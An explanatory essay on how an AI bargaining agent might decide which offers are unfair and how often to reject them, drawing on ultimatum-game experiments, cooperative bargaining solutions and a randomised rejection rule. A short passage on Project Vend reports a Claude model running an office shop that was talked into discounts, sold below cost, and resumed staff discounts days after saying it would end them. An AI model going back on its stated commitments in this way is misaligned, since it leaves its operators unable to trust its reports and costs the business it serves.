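# Designing punishment rules for AI agents facing unfair counterparties in bargaining

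## Why refuse an offer that leaves you better off

When two parties can both gain from a deal, they still have to agree on how to divide the gain, and either can block the deal by refusing. A punishment rule for bargaining sets which offers a party rejects as unfair, and how often, even though each rejection costs that party money. Economists have run experiments on such rejections since the late 1970s. The question of when to refuse now also comes up for AI agents, programs that buy, sell or haggle on behalf of a person or a firm.

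Suppose a firm's agent is trying to buy a used forklift that is worth $9,000 to the firm and $6,000 to its current owner. Neither side has anyone else to trade with. Any price in between leaves both better off. Compared with no deal, a sale creates a total gain of $3,000, called the *surplus*, and the price determines how the two sides split it. If they make no deal, the owner keeps the forklift, the firm keeps its money, and neither gains anything. This outcome is the *disagreement point*. Now suppose the owner insists on $8,700. If the agent accepts, the firm gains $300 and the owner gains $2,700. The designer has to decide in advance how the agent should respond to such an offer.

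### The ultimatum game

Economists study a simple version of this problem called the ultimatum game. An experimenter provides 10 dollars for two players to split. One player, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing and the game ends.

The standard analysis works from the last move to the first, a method known as backward induction. Say the responder has an offer of 1 dollar in front of it. Accepting brings 1 dollar and rejecting brings nothing, so a responder that cares only about its own money, and looks only at the offer in hand, accepts. The same comparison holds for every offer above zero. The proposer can work this out beforehand. It has no reason to offer 2 dollars when 1 will do, so it offers 1 and keeps 9. (An offer of zero leaves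 the responder indifferent, which is why some textbooks predict zero and others the smallest coin.)

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. There are many others. Suppose a proposer offers 5 dollars and a responder accepts 5 or more and rejects anything less. If the proposer drops to 4, it gets nothing, and if it goes up to 6, it keeps only 4. The responder can't do better either, because rejecting the offer would lose it 5 dollars, and changing its plan for lower offers would make no difference when no lower offer comes. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that every possible division of the money can be supported in the same way. For example, a responder that insists on 9 dollars and a proposer that offers 9 are also in equilibrium.

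The usual objection to these other equilibria is that they rest on a threat the responder would not want to carry out. If the proposer offers 1 dollar anyway, the responder loses a dollar by rejecting it and gains nothing. A proposer that sees this will ignore the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten turned the objection into a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires each plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, including after offers that nobody makes. "Offer 5, reject less" fails this test, which leaves the outcome in which the proposer takes nearly everything.

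Accepting every offer may still be a bad rule to build into an agent. An agent's *fair share* is the part of the surplus that its chosen standard of fairness assigns to it. Half is the obvious candidate when two strangers divide money that neither has earned, but more complicated cases need more argument. A rule is *exploitable* if a counterparty, whether human or machine, gains by offering less than the fair share. If a responder accepts any positive amount, the proposer can raise its own take from 5 dollars to 9 by offering 1, so that rule is about as exploitable as a rule can be. A responder that accepts 5 or more and rejects anything less follows a *fixed threshold rule*, and a proposer who knows the rule and believes it has nothing to gain from a low offer. The analysis by backward induction assumes that the responder decides afresh after receiving the offer, and that the proposer knows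 this.

### What people do with low offers

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first experiment on the game, which Falk summarises in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. With 4 or 10 marks at stake, 7 of 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37%. A week later, experience had made the proposers greedier. The average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers, leaving those proposers with nothing from that round.

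The sample was tiny, but many later studies have found the same pattern. Across them, Güth and Kocher report average offers of 40 to 50% in the standard game. Responders almost always accept these offers, and accept less often as the offer shrinks.

Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, measured how often people accept offers of different sizes. They showed 306 psychology students at a Californian university 20 offers each for splitting $10, four at every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5, and told them that a randomly chosen few would be paid real money based on their decisions. The students accepted 96% of the $5 offers, 79% at $4, 45% at $3, 27% at $2 and 20% at $1. De Neys, Novitskiy, Geeraerts and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, found similar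 rates in another sample: 98% for an even split, 45% at $3, 17% at $2 and 11% at $1.

These rates are not constant. In a separate study, Calvillo and Burgeno showed 184 other students a single 2-dollar offer, and 54.3% accepted it, twice the rate in the longer series. Perhaps a 2-dollar offer looks worse next to offers of 5, though the two studies were not designed to test that.

Rejection rates also differ widely between communities. *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, compares Kenyan farmers with US students, using data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. In the table below, the proposer's average gain is the amount the proposer keeps multiplied by the chance of acceptance. All amounts are scaled to 10 dollars.

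| Offer | Californian students (Calvillo and Burgeno): accept | Proposer's average gain | Kenyan farmers (CORE Econ): accept | Proposer's average gain | US students (CORE Econ): accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 79% | 4.74 | 96% | 5.76 | 90% | 5.40 |
| 3 | 45% | 3.15 | 52% | 3.64 | 85% | 5.95 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.16 | 10% | 0.80 | 65% | 5.20 |
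| 1 | 20% | 1.80 | 0% | 0.00 | 60% | 5.40 |

If half is the fair share, the Californian students as a group are not exploitable, but the margin is only six cents. The Kenyan farmers are exploitable, but only down to an offer of 4 dollars, below which the proposer's average gain falls sharply. (CORE Econ gives their acceptance rate at 4 dollars as 89% in its text and 96% in its table, but at either rate the proposer gains more on average by offering 4 than 5.) Against the US students in the comparison, every unfair offer in the table earns the proposer more on average than an even split. Proposers in both places behaved as if they knew how their responders would react. About half of the farmers offered 40%, and the US students most often offered 30%, which were the offers with the highest average gain in each group.

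Nationality does not explain the gap. When researchers ran the same experiment in rural Missouri, responders rejected low offers even more readily than the Kenyan farmers did, and almost every proposer offered half. In Papua New Guinea, people commonly turned down offers of *more* than half, perhaps because they disliked the inequality or did not want to owe a debt for so large a gift.

Whether responders reject an offer also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) kept the offer the same and varied the proposer's alternatives. Responders were more willing to accept 2 dollars out of 10 when the proposer had no way to offer more. A responder who cared only about the final division would have no reason to treat these cases differently.

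### Four reasons to reject

People may reject low offers because they dislike unfairness, want a reputation, committed themselves beforehand, or follow a policy that the proposer can predict. These reasons often lead to the same decision, but they require different things of an agent and its surroundings, and a designer can supply some of them better than others.

**Dislike of unfairness.** A responder may refuse an offer because it dislikes having less than the proposer and would pay to avoid it. A model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt subtracts a penalty of α from a player's money for each dollar by which the other player is ahead. Let A be the sum to divide and y the offer, with y below half of A. Accepting is then worth y − α(A − 2y), and rejecting is worth zero because both players get nothing. The responder accepts only if y is greater than αA/(1 + 2α). With 10 dollars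 and α = 1, the cut-off is 3.33 dollars, so the responder accepts 4 and refuses 3. This responder prefers rejecting the 3 dollars even if the proposer never learns why.

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, doubts that inequality is the main thing people object to. He cites an experiment by John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe in which a rejection sent money to a third person. Rejecting could therefore increase inequality, yet the size of that payment did not significantly change how often people rejected offers. He also cites Sally Blount's finding that responders react differently when a computer picks the offer at random. Rotemberg proposes that people expect a minimum of goodwill from others and get angry when an offer shows less. This fits Falk and colleagues' finding better than the inequality model does, because an offer from someone with no better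 option reveals little about their goodwill.

Moral principle seems to explain these refusals less well than one might expect. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models a responder who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In the model, this concern alone never leads the responder to reject a positive offer. Some spite, which the paper equates with dislike of being behind, is both necessary and sufficient for rejection. If people are already somewhat spiteful, moral concern raises the lowest offer they will accept.

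A designer can make an agent averse to unfairness by penalizing unequal outcomes in its objective or by training it to reject low offers. The agent's owner probably should not want this, because the agent would turn down beneficial but unfair deals even where rejection changes nobody's behaviour. The owner, who may care only about the price, would lose the gains from those deals.

**Reputation.** A responder that will meet the same proposer again, or whose conduct other proposers hear about, can reject an offer and give up 1 dollar today to get better offers later. Even a responder that cares only about its own earnings can have this reason to reject. Reputation cannot directly explain rejections in one-off games between anonymous strangers, though people may bring habits into the laboratory that serve them well outside it. A designer can give an agent a stable name and make it behave consistently,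 but does not control whether somebody keeps a record of that behavior, whether future counterparties consult it, or whether there will be future deals worth the sacrifice.

**Commitment** means that the responder gives up the power to accept a low offer before the offer arrives. The threat to reject 1 dollar was empty because the responder could change its mind, and removing the power to accept makes the threat credible. People find this hard to arrange. It is easier with software, because a firm can withhold from its agent the authority to pay more than 7,500 dollars for the forklift. The commitment works only if the seller learns of it in time and believes that no manager will step in at the last minute to save the deal. It also works as well for unfair demands as for fair ones. A buyer that can commit to rejecting anything less than half can also commit to demanding nine tenths, and if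 the seller has done the same, no deal is possible.

**A predictable policy.** A proposer may be able to predict how a responder will treat each offer because it has studied past decisions, run the same software, or read the rule. The offer then depends on the responder's rule, so the responder has a reason to compare whole rules by the offers they lead to instead of judging each offer alone. The rule "accept anything" leads to an offer of 1 dollar, while "accept 5 or more" leads to an offer of 5. A responder following the second rule rejects 1 dollar even though, unlike a committed responder, it is still able to accept.

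Philosophers disagree about whether that last step is rational. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent should weigh only what its act causes. The low offer has already arrived, so the agent should take the dollar. Supporters of a rival view, logical decision theory, reply that the proposer chose the offer by predicting the responder's reasoning. They think the responder should therefore choose as though it were setting the output of that reasoning wherever anyone computes it, including in the proposer's prediction. The dispute matters less to a designer than to the agent, because the designer picks the rule before any offer exists. At that point, even under causal decision theory, the designer should pick a rule that draws better offers, as long as counterparties can tell which rule the agent runs. An agent left to reason afresh about each offer might still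 abandon the rule.

Evidence suggests that human responders also care how a refusal affects the proposer. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which two responders received the same offer and the proposer needed only one of them to accept, so a responder who refused could no longer be sure of costing the proposer anything. Individual responders rejected offers less often, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the money to 26%.

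Of these reasons for refusing, the designer of an AI agent has most control over commitment and a predictable policy. Reputation also helps where records exist. The designer must still decide which offers count as unfair, and whether the agent should reject all of them or only some. For example, an agent that rejects every offer below half will lose a deal with a proposer who sincerely believes that 4.90 dollars is fair.

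### An agent that gave way

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early case. For about a month, one of Anthropic's Claude models ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The model chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into many discount codes, and it gave some goods away. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

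The customers were colleagues of the people running the trial, and some were clearly haggling for fun, so the trial is weak evidence of how often ordinary buyers would press so hard. The model also made a more basic mistake than accepting a small share of the surplus. It sold some goods below cost, which left it worse off than its disagreement point of no sale. A rule that accepted every deal better than no deal and refused the rest would have prevented those sales, but it would also have let customers bargain the price of everything else down to a cent above cost.

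## Deciding which offers are unfair

To reject a price of one cent above cost as unfair, an agent needs to compare it with a price that would give each side its fair share. Economists have several ways of calculating that fair price, which produce the same result in simple cases but different results once one side faces a constraint.

Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to its only potential buyer. A sale creates a surplus of $3,000. At a price of p dollars, the seller gains p − 5,000 and the buyer gains 8,000 − p. Without a deal, neither gains anything. An even split of the surplus puts the price at $6,500. Now suppose the buyer can pay at most $6,000 and offers $5,750. The seller's agent has to decide whether that offer is fair.

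### Five standards applied to one car

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the usual way of modeling bargaining. A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of payoffs that two parties could reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one pair from any such problem. Theorists argue for a solution by listing properties it ought to have, called axioms, and proving that it is the only rule with all of them.

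The best-known solution comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are what the parties get without a deal, the Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). For the car at price p, this product is (p − 5,000)(8,000 − p), which is largest at $6,500. If the buyer can't pay more than $6,000, the solution is $6,000, because the product increases with the price up to that limit.

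The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also looks at how much each party could have hoped for. Let a₁ be the most that party 1 could get from a deal that leaves party 2 no worse off than no deal, and a₂ the same for party 2. The solution is the best deal at which both get an equal fraction of their highest possible gain:

(x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

Without a budget limit, each party could gain at most the full $3,000, and the price is again $6,500. With the limit, the seller can gain at most $1,000, while the buyer could still gain $3,000. If each party gets the same fraction of its maximum gain, the price is $5,750, and the buyer gains $2,250, three times the seller's $750.

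The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller of the two gains. This gives a price of $6,500 without the limit and $6,000 with it. At $6,000 the gains are $1,000 and $2,000, and making them equal would require the buyer to throw away $1,000, which would help nobody. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the gains, x₁ + x₂. This sum is $3,000 at every price, so the utilitarian standard favours a sale over no sale but does not determine the price.

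The Shapley value was designed for groups of any size. Imagine the n parties joining a project one at a time, in random order, with each claiming whatever its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is its average claim over all orders. If v(S) is what a group S can earn by itself, party i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. Neither the buyer nor the seller can earn anything alone, and together they earn $3,000, so each gets $1,500. The formula assumes that money can move freely between the parties. A budget limit doesn't enter into it, and the answer stays at $6,500 even when the buyer can't pay that much.

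| Standard | No budget limit | Buyer's limit $7,000 | Buyer's limit $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $6,500 | $6,500 | $6,000 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $6,500 | $6,200 | $5,750 |
| Egalitarian | $6,500 | $6,500 | $6,000 |
| Utilitarian | no choice | no choice | no choice |
| Shapley | $6,500 | $6,500 | $6,500 (buyer can't pay) |

So $5,750 from the buyer with $6,000 is exactly fair by the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and $250 too low by the Nash and egalitarian ones.

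The $7,000 limit shows what supporters of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions disagree about. Nash showed that his solution is the only one with four properties. It never selects a deal if another would make one party better off at no cost to the other. It treats parties in identical positions identically. It does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. Finally, it satisfies contraction independence, which means that the chosen deal stays the same if only other deals become unavailable. A $7,000 limit rules out only prices above $6,500, so under contraction independence the chosen deal should not change.

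Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence and replaced it with the requirement that a party should not end up with less when the possible deals expand without changing the other party's best possible outcome. Under their solution, the $7,000 limit costs the seller $300, even though it rules out only prices above the even split. The argument for this is that a seller who could have asked for $8,000 had something to give up in bargaining. The Nash solution has a practical advantage for an agent that faces strategic buyers, because a buyer gains nothing under it by pretending that it can't pay more than $7,000.

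The economist Nalebuff (2019) observes that people compare either what each side gains or what each side gives up relative to its ideal outcome, whichever favours them. With the $6,000 limit, a seller who asks for equal gains will want as much of the $6,000 as possible. A buyer can reply that the seller's ideal price was $6,000 and its own was $5,000, so equal sacrifice means $5,500. Nalebuff faced this problem when he had to divide a $5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times as large.

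Theory has not settled the choice either. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) supposes that people can break a bargaining norm at some cost, and looks for the norms that a society could most easily sustain. Depending on the technological assumptions, these are the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, among others. A designer therefore has to pick a standard before the bargaining starts, because an agent free to choose one during the talks could do what Nalebuff describes.

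Unreasonable outcomes are easier to identify than the best one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call an outcome unreasonable if no impartial welfare function would prefer it. A function is impartial if swapping the two parties doesn't change the score. In their example, an outcome that pays the parties 1 and 11 has a lower total and more inequality than one that pays them 15 and 10, and it leaves the worse-off party with less. The test is weaker when the parties are bargaining only over price, because the total never changes and a function that rewards inequality is also impartial. If the designer rules out such functions, no standard supports an offer of $5,100 for the car, but one supports $5,750.

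### Why dollars are not enough

The solutions compare utilities, numbers that represent a party's preferences, including those among gambles. If you double all of a party's utilities, or add 100 to each, they still represent the same preferences. Observing the seller's choices therefore cannot show that one unit of the seller's utility equals one unit of the buyer's.

Rescaling one side's gains changes the price under some standards but not others. If each dollar of the seller's gain counts as two units and each dollar of the buyer's still counts as one, the egalitarian price without a budget limit drops from $6,500 to $6,000, because the seller now needs fewer dollars to match the buyer. Under the utilitarian standard, all prices were equally good before, but now the best price is $8,000, which gives the seller everything. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky prices don't change, because doubling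 one side's gains changes neither which price maximizes the product of the gains nor the fraction of its maximum gain that each side gets at a given price.

An agent could measure each side's gain in dollars. This seems reasonable for two firms that make many deals, since a dollar is worth about the same to each from one deal to the next. Dollars are a less neutral measure between a rich buyer and a poor seller, because the same $1,000 may matter far more to the seller, and the agent cannot measure how much more.

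Another drawback of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is that they penalise caution. Suppose the seller is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its gain, while the buyer is risk-neutral. The Nash price falls from $6,500 to $6,000, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky price to about $6,146. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, a party does better under either solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. This makes sense as a prediction, because a cautious seller will settle for less to be sure of a sale, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness. Nash meant his solution to describe what rational bargainers would do, and a designer who uses it to judge offers should probably apply it to monetary gains and ignore attitudes to risk.

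### How a counterparty can shift the fair price

Every fairness standard depends on facts that the counterparty knows better than the agent does. Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so an even split sets the price at $6,500. If the seller claims the car is worth $6,000 to it, the price rises to $7,000. If the buyer also understates its value by $1,000, the price returns to $6,500. Larger lies can prevent a deal, because a seller who claims $7,000 and a buyer who claims $6,500 seem to have no surplus to divide.

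Buyers can also gain by understating their budgets. A buyer who could afford $8,000 but convincingly claims a limit of $6,000 saves $500 under the Nash standard and $750 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard. A standard that makes more allowance for poor buyers gives other buyers a stronger incentive to pretend to be poor.

Kıbrıs describes one kind of misreporting that does little harm. In a game where two parties report their attitudes to risk and the Nash solution then sets a tariff, each does best to claim to be risk-neutral, whatever the other reports. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that when the parties divide a single good this way, they end up with equal shares. That result assumes that everyone knows which outcomes each party prefers, and that only their attitudes to risk are private. A car buyer can also lie about the highest price it would pay, so the result offers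 the seller's agent little protection.

A seller can raise the price that a fairness rule gives by adding people to the deal, as well as by lying. Suppose the seller brings in a co-owner who must also sign. The Shapley value gives each of the three parties $1,000, so the two sellers together get $2,000 and the price rises to $7,000. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same result when applied to three parties. An agent should therefore base the number of parties on how many independent interests there are, rather than on how many people must sign.

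A party can also move the fair price without lying, by making the other side's disagreement point worse. Say the buyer could flood the seller's business with bogus complaints, at no cost to itself, and do $1,000 of damage. It tells the seller it will do this if the talks fail. The seller's gain from a deal, measured from the new disagreement point, is p − 4,000, so the threat alone lowers the even split by $500, to $6,000.

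*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives the same arithmetic for the CoCo value, a related solution for games where the parties can pay each other. Diffractor warns that if agents adopted it as their rule, each would have a reason to invent nastier and nastier ways of hurting the others. The problem is that the threatening party chooses the complaints as its fallback only because it expects the other side to pay to avoid them. If negotiations did start to fail, it would wish it had planned something else.

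Diffractor's alternative takes the fallback from a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan, possibly using a shared random signal, in which neither party would gain by changing only its own part. The parties then choose the deal with the largest total and split the gain over the fallback evenly. If filing complaints would cost the buyer even a dollar's worth of time, it would not file them once the talks had failed. The fallback then contains no complaints, and the fair price goes back to $6,500.

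Diffractor names two big problems with this and asks readers to treat the question as open. The first is that a game can have many correlated equilibria, with no principled way to choose among them. In the car example, if the buyer loses nothing by filing complaints, then filing and not filing are equally good for it once talks have failed. Both are equilibria, and the fair price could be anything from $6,000 to $6,500. The second problem is that with more than two parties, what a coalition can earn depends on whether the outsiders work together or fight each other.

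A reader objected that a fallback that excludes threats could be unrealistic, because an agent free to choose its whole policy might well choose to carry out a threat. The reader suggested using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback, but noted that conflicts people avoid leave no evidence of how they would have ended. This version may still be the easiest to build for an agent with records of many failed negotiations.

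### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a more elaborate answer, the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. Imagine that party 1 moves first and can commit itself, while party 2 simply does what is best for itself in response. Party 1 can then pay party 2 just enough to cooperate and keep the rest. For each action open to party 1, take the highest total the two could then reach and subtract the most that party 2 could get by acting only for itself. The largest such difference is E₁. Swap the roles to get E₂, and let M be the largest total available in the whole game. Party 1's ROSE value is

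M/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2.

If buyer and seller must both agree on a price, each could extract the full $3,000 by moving first. The ROSE value gives each of them $1,500, at a price of $6,500. If the buyer commits to doing $1,000 of damage whatever the seller does, the total falls by $1,000, and so does the amount the seller can get for itself. E for the buyer is therefore unchanged, and the buyer gains nothing from the threat.

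Most threats are conditional, though, and the ROSE value is much weaker against these. If the buyer will file complaints only when the seller refuses its price, the threat lowers the seller's payoff from refusing but doesn't reduce the total payoff from agreeing. The buyer can now extract $4,000, and the price falls to $6,000, as it did under the Nash solution. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the party making them. Under the ROSE value, however, no threat can raise a party's payoff above the best that the game itself offers it.

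Diffractor had other reservations about the ROSE value. The proof that it is the only acceptable solution covers just a simple case, in which one party acts and the other can only pay. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, and the parties would then have to bargain over which to use. The value also doesn't follow from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

In the car example, a $6,000 budget limit puts the ROSE solution at $5,500, halfway between the buyer's ideal price and the seller's, so a buyer gains more by claiming a false limit than under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The result also depends on how the designer models the sale. If the seller alone decides whether to hand over the car, and the buyer can only offer money, the ROSE value gives the seller barely more than $5,000. The fallback proposal seems more useful for an ordinary purchase. Under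 it, the designer works out what the counterparty would do for its own benefit if talks failed, and ignores harm that it would inflict only as leverage.

### Low offers that are not unfair

An offer is low if it gives the agent less than an even split of the surplus, as the agent estimates it. Whether the offer is also unfair depends on whether it gives the agent less than its fair share, given the counterparty's real position. The responders in Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment seemed to draw this distinction when they made allowance for proposers who had no better option. An agent needs evidence to do the same, and the kind of evidence depends on the counterparty's excuse for the low offer.

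The higher the seller's costs, the smaller the surplus to be divided. Suppose the agent is buying a car that it values at $8,000, and the seller asks $7,250. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller, the agent would get only a quarter of the surplus. But if the seller has a firm offer of $6,500 from someone else, the surplus is just $1,500, and $7,250 splits it evenly. The agent should ask for the other offer in writing, or for the price of a replacement, and compare these with recent sales of similar cars. A repair bill from last year proves little, because the seller has spent that money whether or not the car sells.

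A buyer's tight budget does not change the surplus, but it rules out some ways of dividing it. Bank statements, a refused loan or a spending limit published before the talks would support the buyer's claim of a tight budget. The agent can also test the claim by offering terms that get around the limit, such as $5,750 now and $750 in six months. If the buyer can pay on those terms, the limit no longer restricts the total price and the fair price is $6,500 again. A refusal is only weak evidence of bluffing, since the buyer may expect to be just as short of cash in six months.

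Lack of authority is harder to judge, because the limit may itself be a bargaining tactic. An employee whose manager has forbidden any price above $5,750 can't offer more, but the manager can. If the manager set the limit to get a lower price from this seller, the agent should ignore it when working out the fair price. To find out, the agent can look at who set the limit, when they set it, and whether it applies to every seller. It can also ask the employee to take a higher price to their superiors and see whether anyone can approve it.

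The agent may also misread the offer itself, especially when the price comes bundled with a warranty, a delivery date and fees. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) models a responder who cannot see exactly how much the other side has claimed. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both sides know each other's preferences perfectly, and noisier observation makes it more likely. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter greedy claims if the claimant also sees the signal the responder acts on, but may be unable to if that signal is private. An agent that rejects an offer as unfair should therefore tell the counterparty how it valued the whole package and which costs and limits it assumed.

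## How often to reject an unfair offer

After an agent has judged an offer unfair and told the counterparty why, it must still accept or reject the offer. It could accept every offer that beats no deal, or reject every offer below its fair share. Under the *randomised rejection rule*, which lies between these two policies, the agent accepts an unfair offer with a probability set so that the proposer does slightly worse, on average, than by making a fair offer.

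The table below compares the three rules when the players divide 10 dollars and a fair share is 5 dollars. Each pair of amounts gives the proposer's average gain, then the responder's.

| Offer | Accept everything | Fixed threshold | Randomised rule: chance of acceptance | Randomised rule: average gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 and 5.00 | 5.00 and 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 and 5.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 and 4.00 | 0 and 0 | just under 83% | just under 5.00 and 3.33 |
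| 3 | 7.00 and 3.00 | 0 and 0 | just under 71% | just under 5.00 and 2.14 |
| 2 | 8.00 and 2.00 | 0 and 0 | just under 63% | just under 5.00 and 1.25 |
| 1 | 9.00 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 | just under 56% | just under 5.00 and 0.56 |

Against a proposer that knows the rule and cares only about money, the fixed threshold and the randomised rule earn the agent the same amount, because both lead to an offer of 5 dollars. They differ only when the proposer makes a low offer, perhaps because it made a mistake, didn't know the rule, or thinks 4 dollars is fair. The fixed threshold then destroys the whole 10 dollars, while the randomised rule destroys a sixth of it on average.

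### Calculating the odds

Let T be what the counterparty gets if the agent accepts its offer, d what it gets if the agent rejects, and F what it would get from a fair deal. If the agent accepts with probability p, the counterparty gets pT + (1 − p)d on average. The unfair offer doesn't pay as long as

pT + (1 − p)d < F, which means p < (F − d)/(T − d).

The agent accepts with a probability just under this limit. For an offer of 4 dollars out of 10, T is 6, d is 0 and F is 5, so the limit is 5/6. A lower offer raises T, which lowers the limit. The formula applies only when T is greater than F. Otherwise, the counterparty is asking for no more than its fair share, and the agent should accept.

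The same formula applies to the forklift owner who insisted on $8,700. The forklift was worth $9,000 to the firm and $6,000 to the owner. The owner would gain $2,700 at that price and $1,500 from an even split, so the limit is 1,500/2,700, or about 56%. The agent should pay $8,700 slightly more than half the time and otherwise walk away. The firm then gains about $167 on average, less than the $300 it would gain by always accepting, but an owner who knows the rule has no reason to ask for $8,700.

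How often the agent must reject an unfair offer depends on what the counterparty stands to gain by being unfair and what it stands to lose if the deal fails. The agent's own gains and losses affect this rate only by helping to determine what is fair.

### Where the rule came from

The idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) begins with two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

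Suppose one agent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, as long as the other always cooperates. The demanding agent would then get 14 points and the other 9. Nine is better than 8, but others will keep offering this bargain to an agent known to accept it. Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would at the fair result. An agent could therefore settle for 10 points while the other gets 11, because the other would have got 12 by being fair.

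That version works only if a suitable in-between bargain exists. An agent can create one in any game by randomising. If it accepts the demand for 14 points just under two thirds of the time, and both agents defect throughout otherwise, the demanding agent averages just under 12 points and the randomising agent about 8.67.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the odds for dividing 10 dollars. He offers them as an informal suggestion and notes that nobody had derived such a solution from a full theory of rational decision. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises and generalises the 2013 idea. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

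The rule also appears in Yudkowsky's web novel *planecrash*, where older children teach it to younger ones who are dividing 12 sweets. A child offered 5 of the 12 should accept slightly less than six times in seven. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online post about using the rule in practice, quotes the passage with the numbers changed to fit 10 dollars. The children learn that the rule is meant to ensure that nobody gains by distorting their estimate of what is fair. It isn't meant as retaliation, because a low offer may be an honest mistake.

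### Why the agent needs a margin

If the agent accepted 4 dollars exactly five times in six, the proposer would average 5 dollars whether it offered 4 or 5, so it would have no reason to prefer the fair offer. Stuart Armstrong suggested a scheme of this kind, in which an unfair party loses nothing by being unfair, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Another reader objected that some agents, which he or she called "pirates", might break ties by choosing whatever hurts the other side most. Even without pirates, a tiny error in the proposer's calculation could lead it to make the low offer.

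Yudkowsky builds in a margin by raising the limit to a power slightly above one. For an offer of q dollars, the chance of acceptance is

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The agent accepts a $4 offer 83.2% of the time, so the proposer averages about $4.99. It accepts a $1 offer 55.2% of the time, so the proposer averages about $4.97. The proposer's average falls further below $5 as the offer gets worse, so a proposer that is going to be unfair does better by being less unfair.

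These margins look too small for practical use. Compared with an even split, a proposer that offers $4 loses about a cent on average, while the responder loses $1.67. Overestimating the chance of acceptance by one percentage point adds six cents to what the proposer expects from the low offer, enough to make it look profitable. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised a related concern that overoptimistic proposers might try their luck rather than meet the responder's demand. Under a fixed threshold, offers below the threshold have no chance of being accepted.

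A wider margin costs the agent little. If the agent accepts a 4-dollar offer 79% of the time instead of 83%, making that offer costs the proposer 25 cents on average. The agent loses about 17 cents per such offer, and nothing when offers are fair. The wider margin also gives some protection against proposers who make low offers hoping to meet a more lenient responder.

### Gentler and harsher curves

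A simpler rule is to accept each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so that the agent accepts $4 out of $10 in 40% of cases. The proposer's average gain from an offer of y dollars is then (10 − y) × y/10, which is highest at y = 5. The rule leads to even offers, but the agent turns down half of them, and each side averages only $2.50. If a proposer offers $4, the agent averages $1.60, less than half what it would get under the randomised rule.

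Doubling those probabilities, up to a maximum of 100%, removes most of the waste. The agent then accepts every offer of $5, 80% of offers of $4 and 60% of offers of $3. The proposer averages $4.80 by offering $4 and $4.20 by offering $3, so being unfair now has a noticeable cost. A designer who wants a clear penalty and a rule that a counterparty can understand in one sentence could reasonably choose this one.

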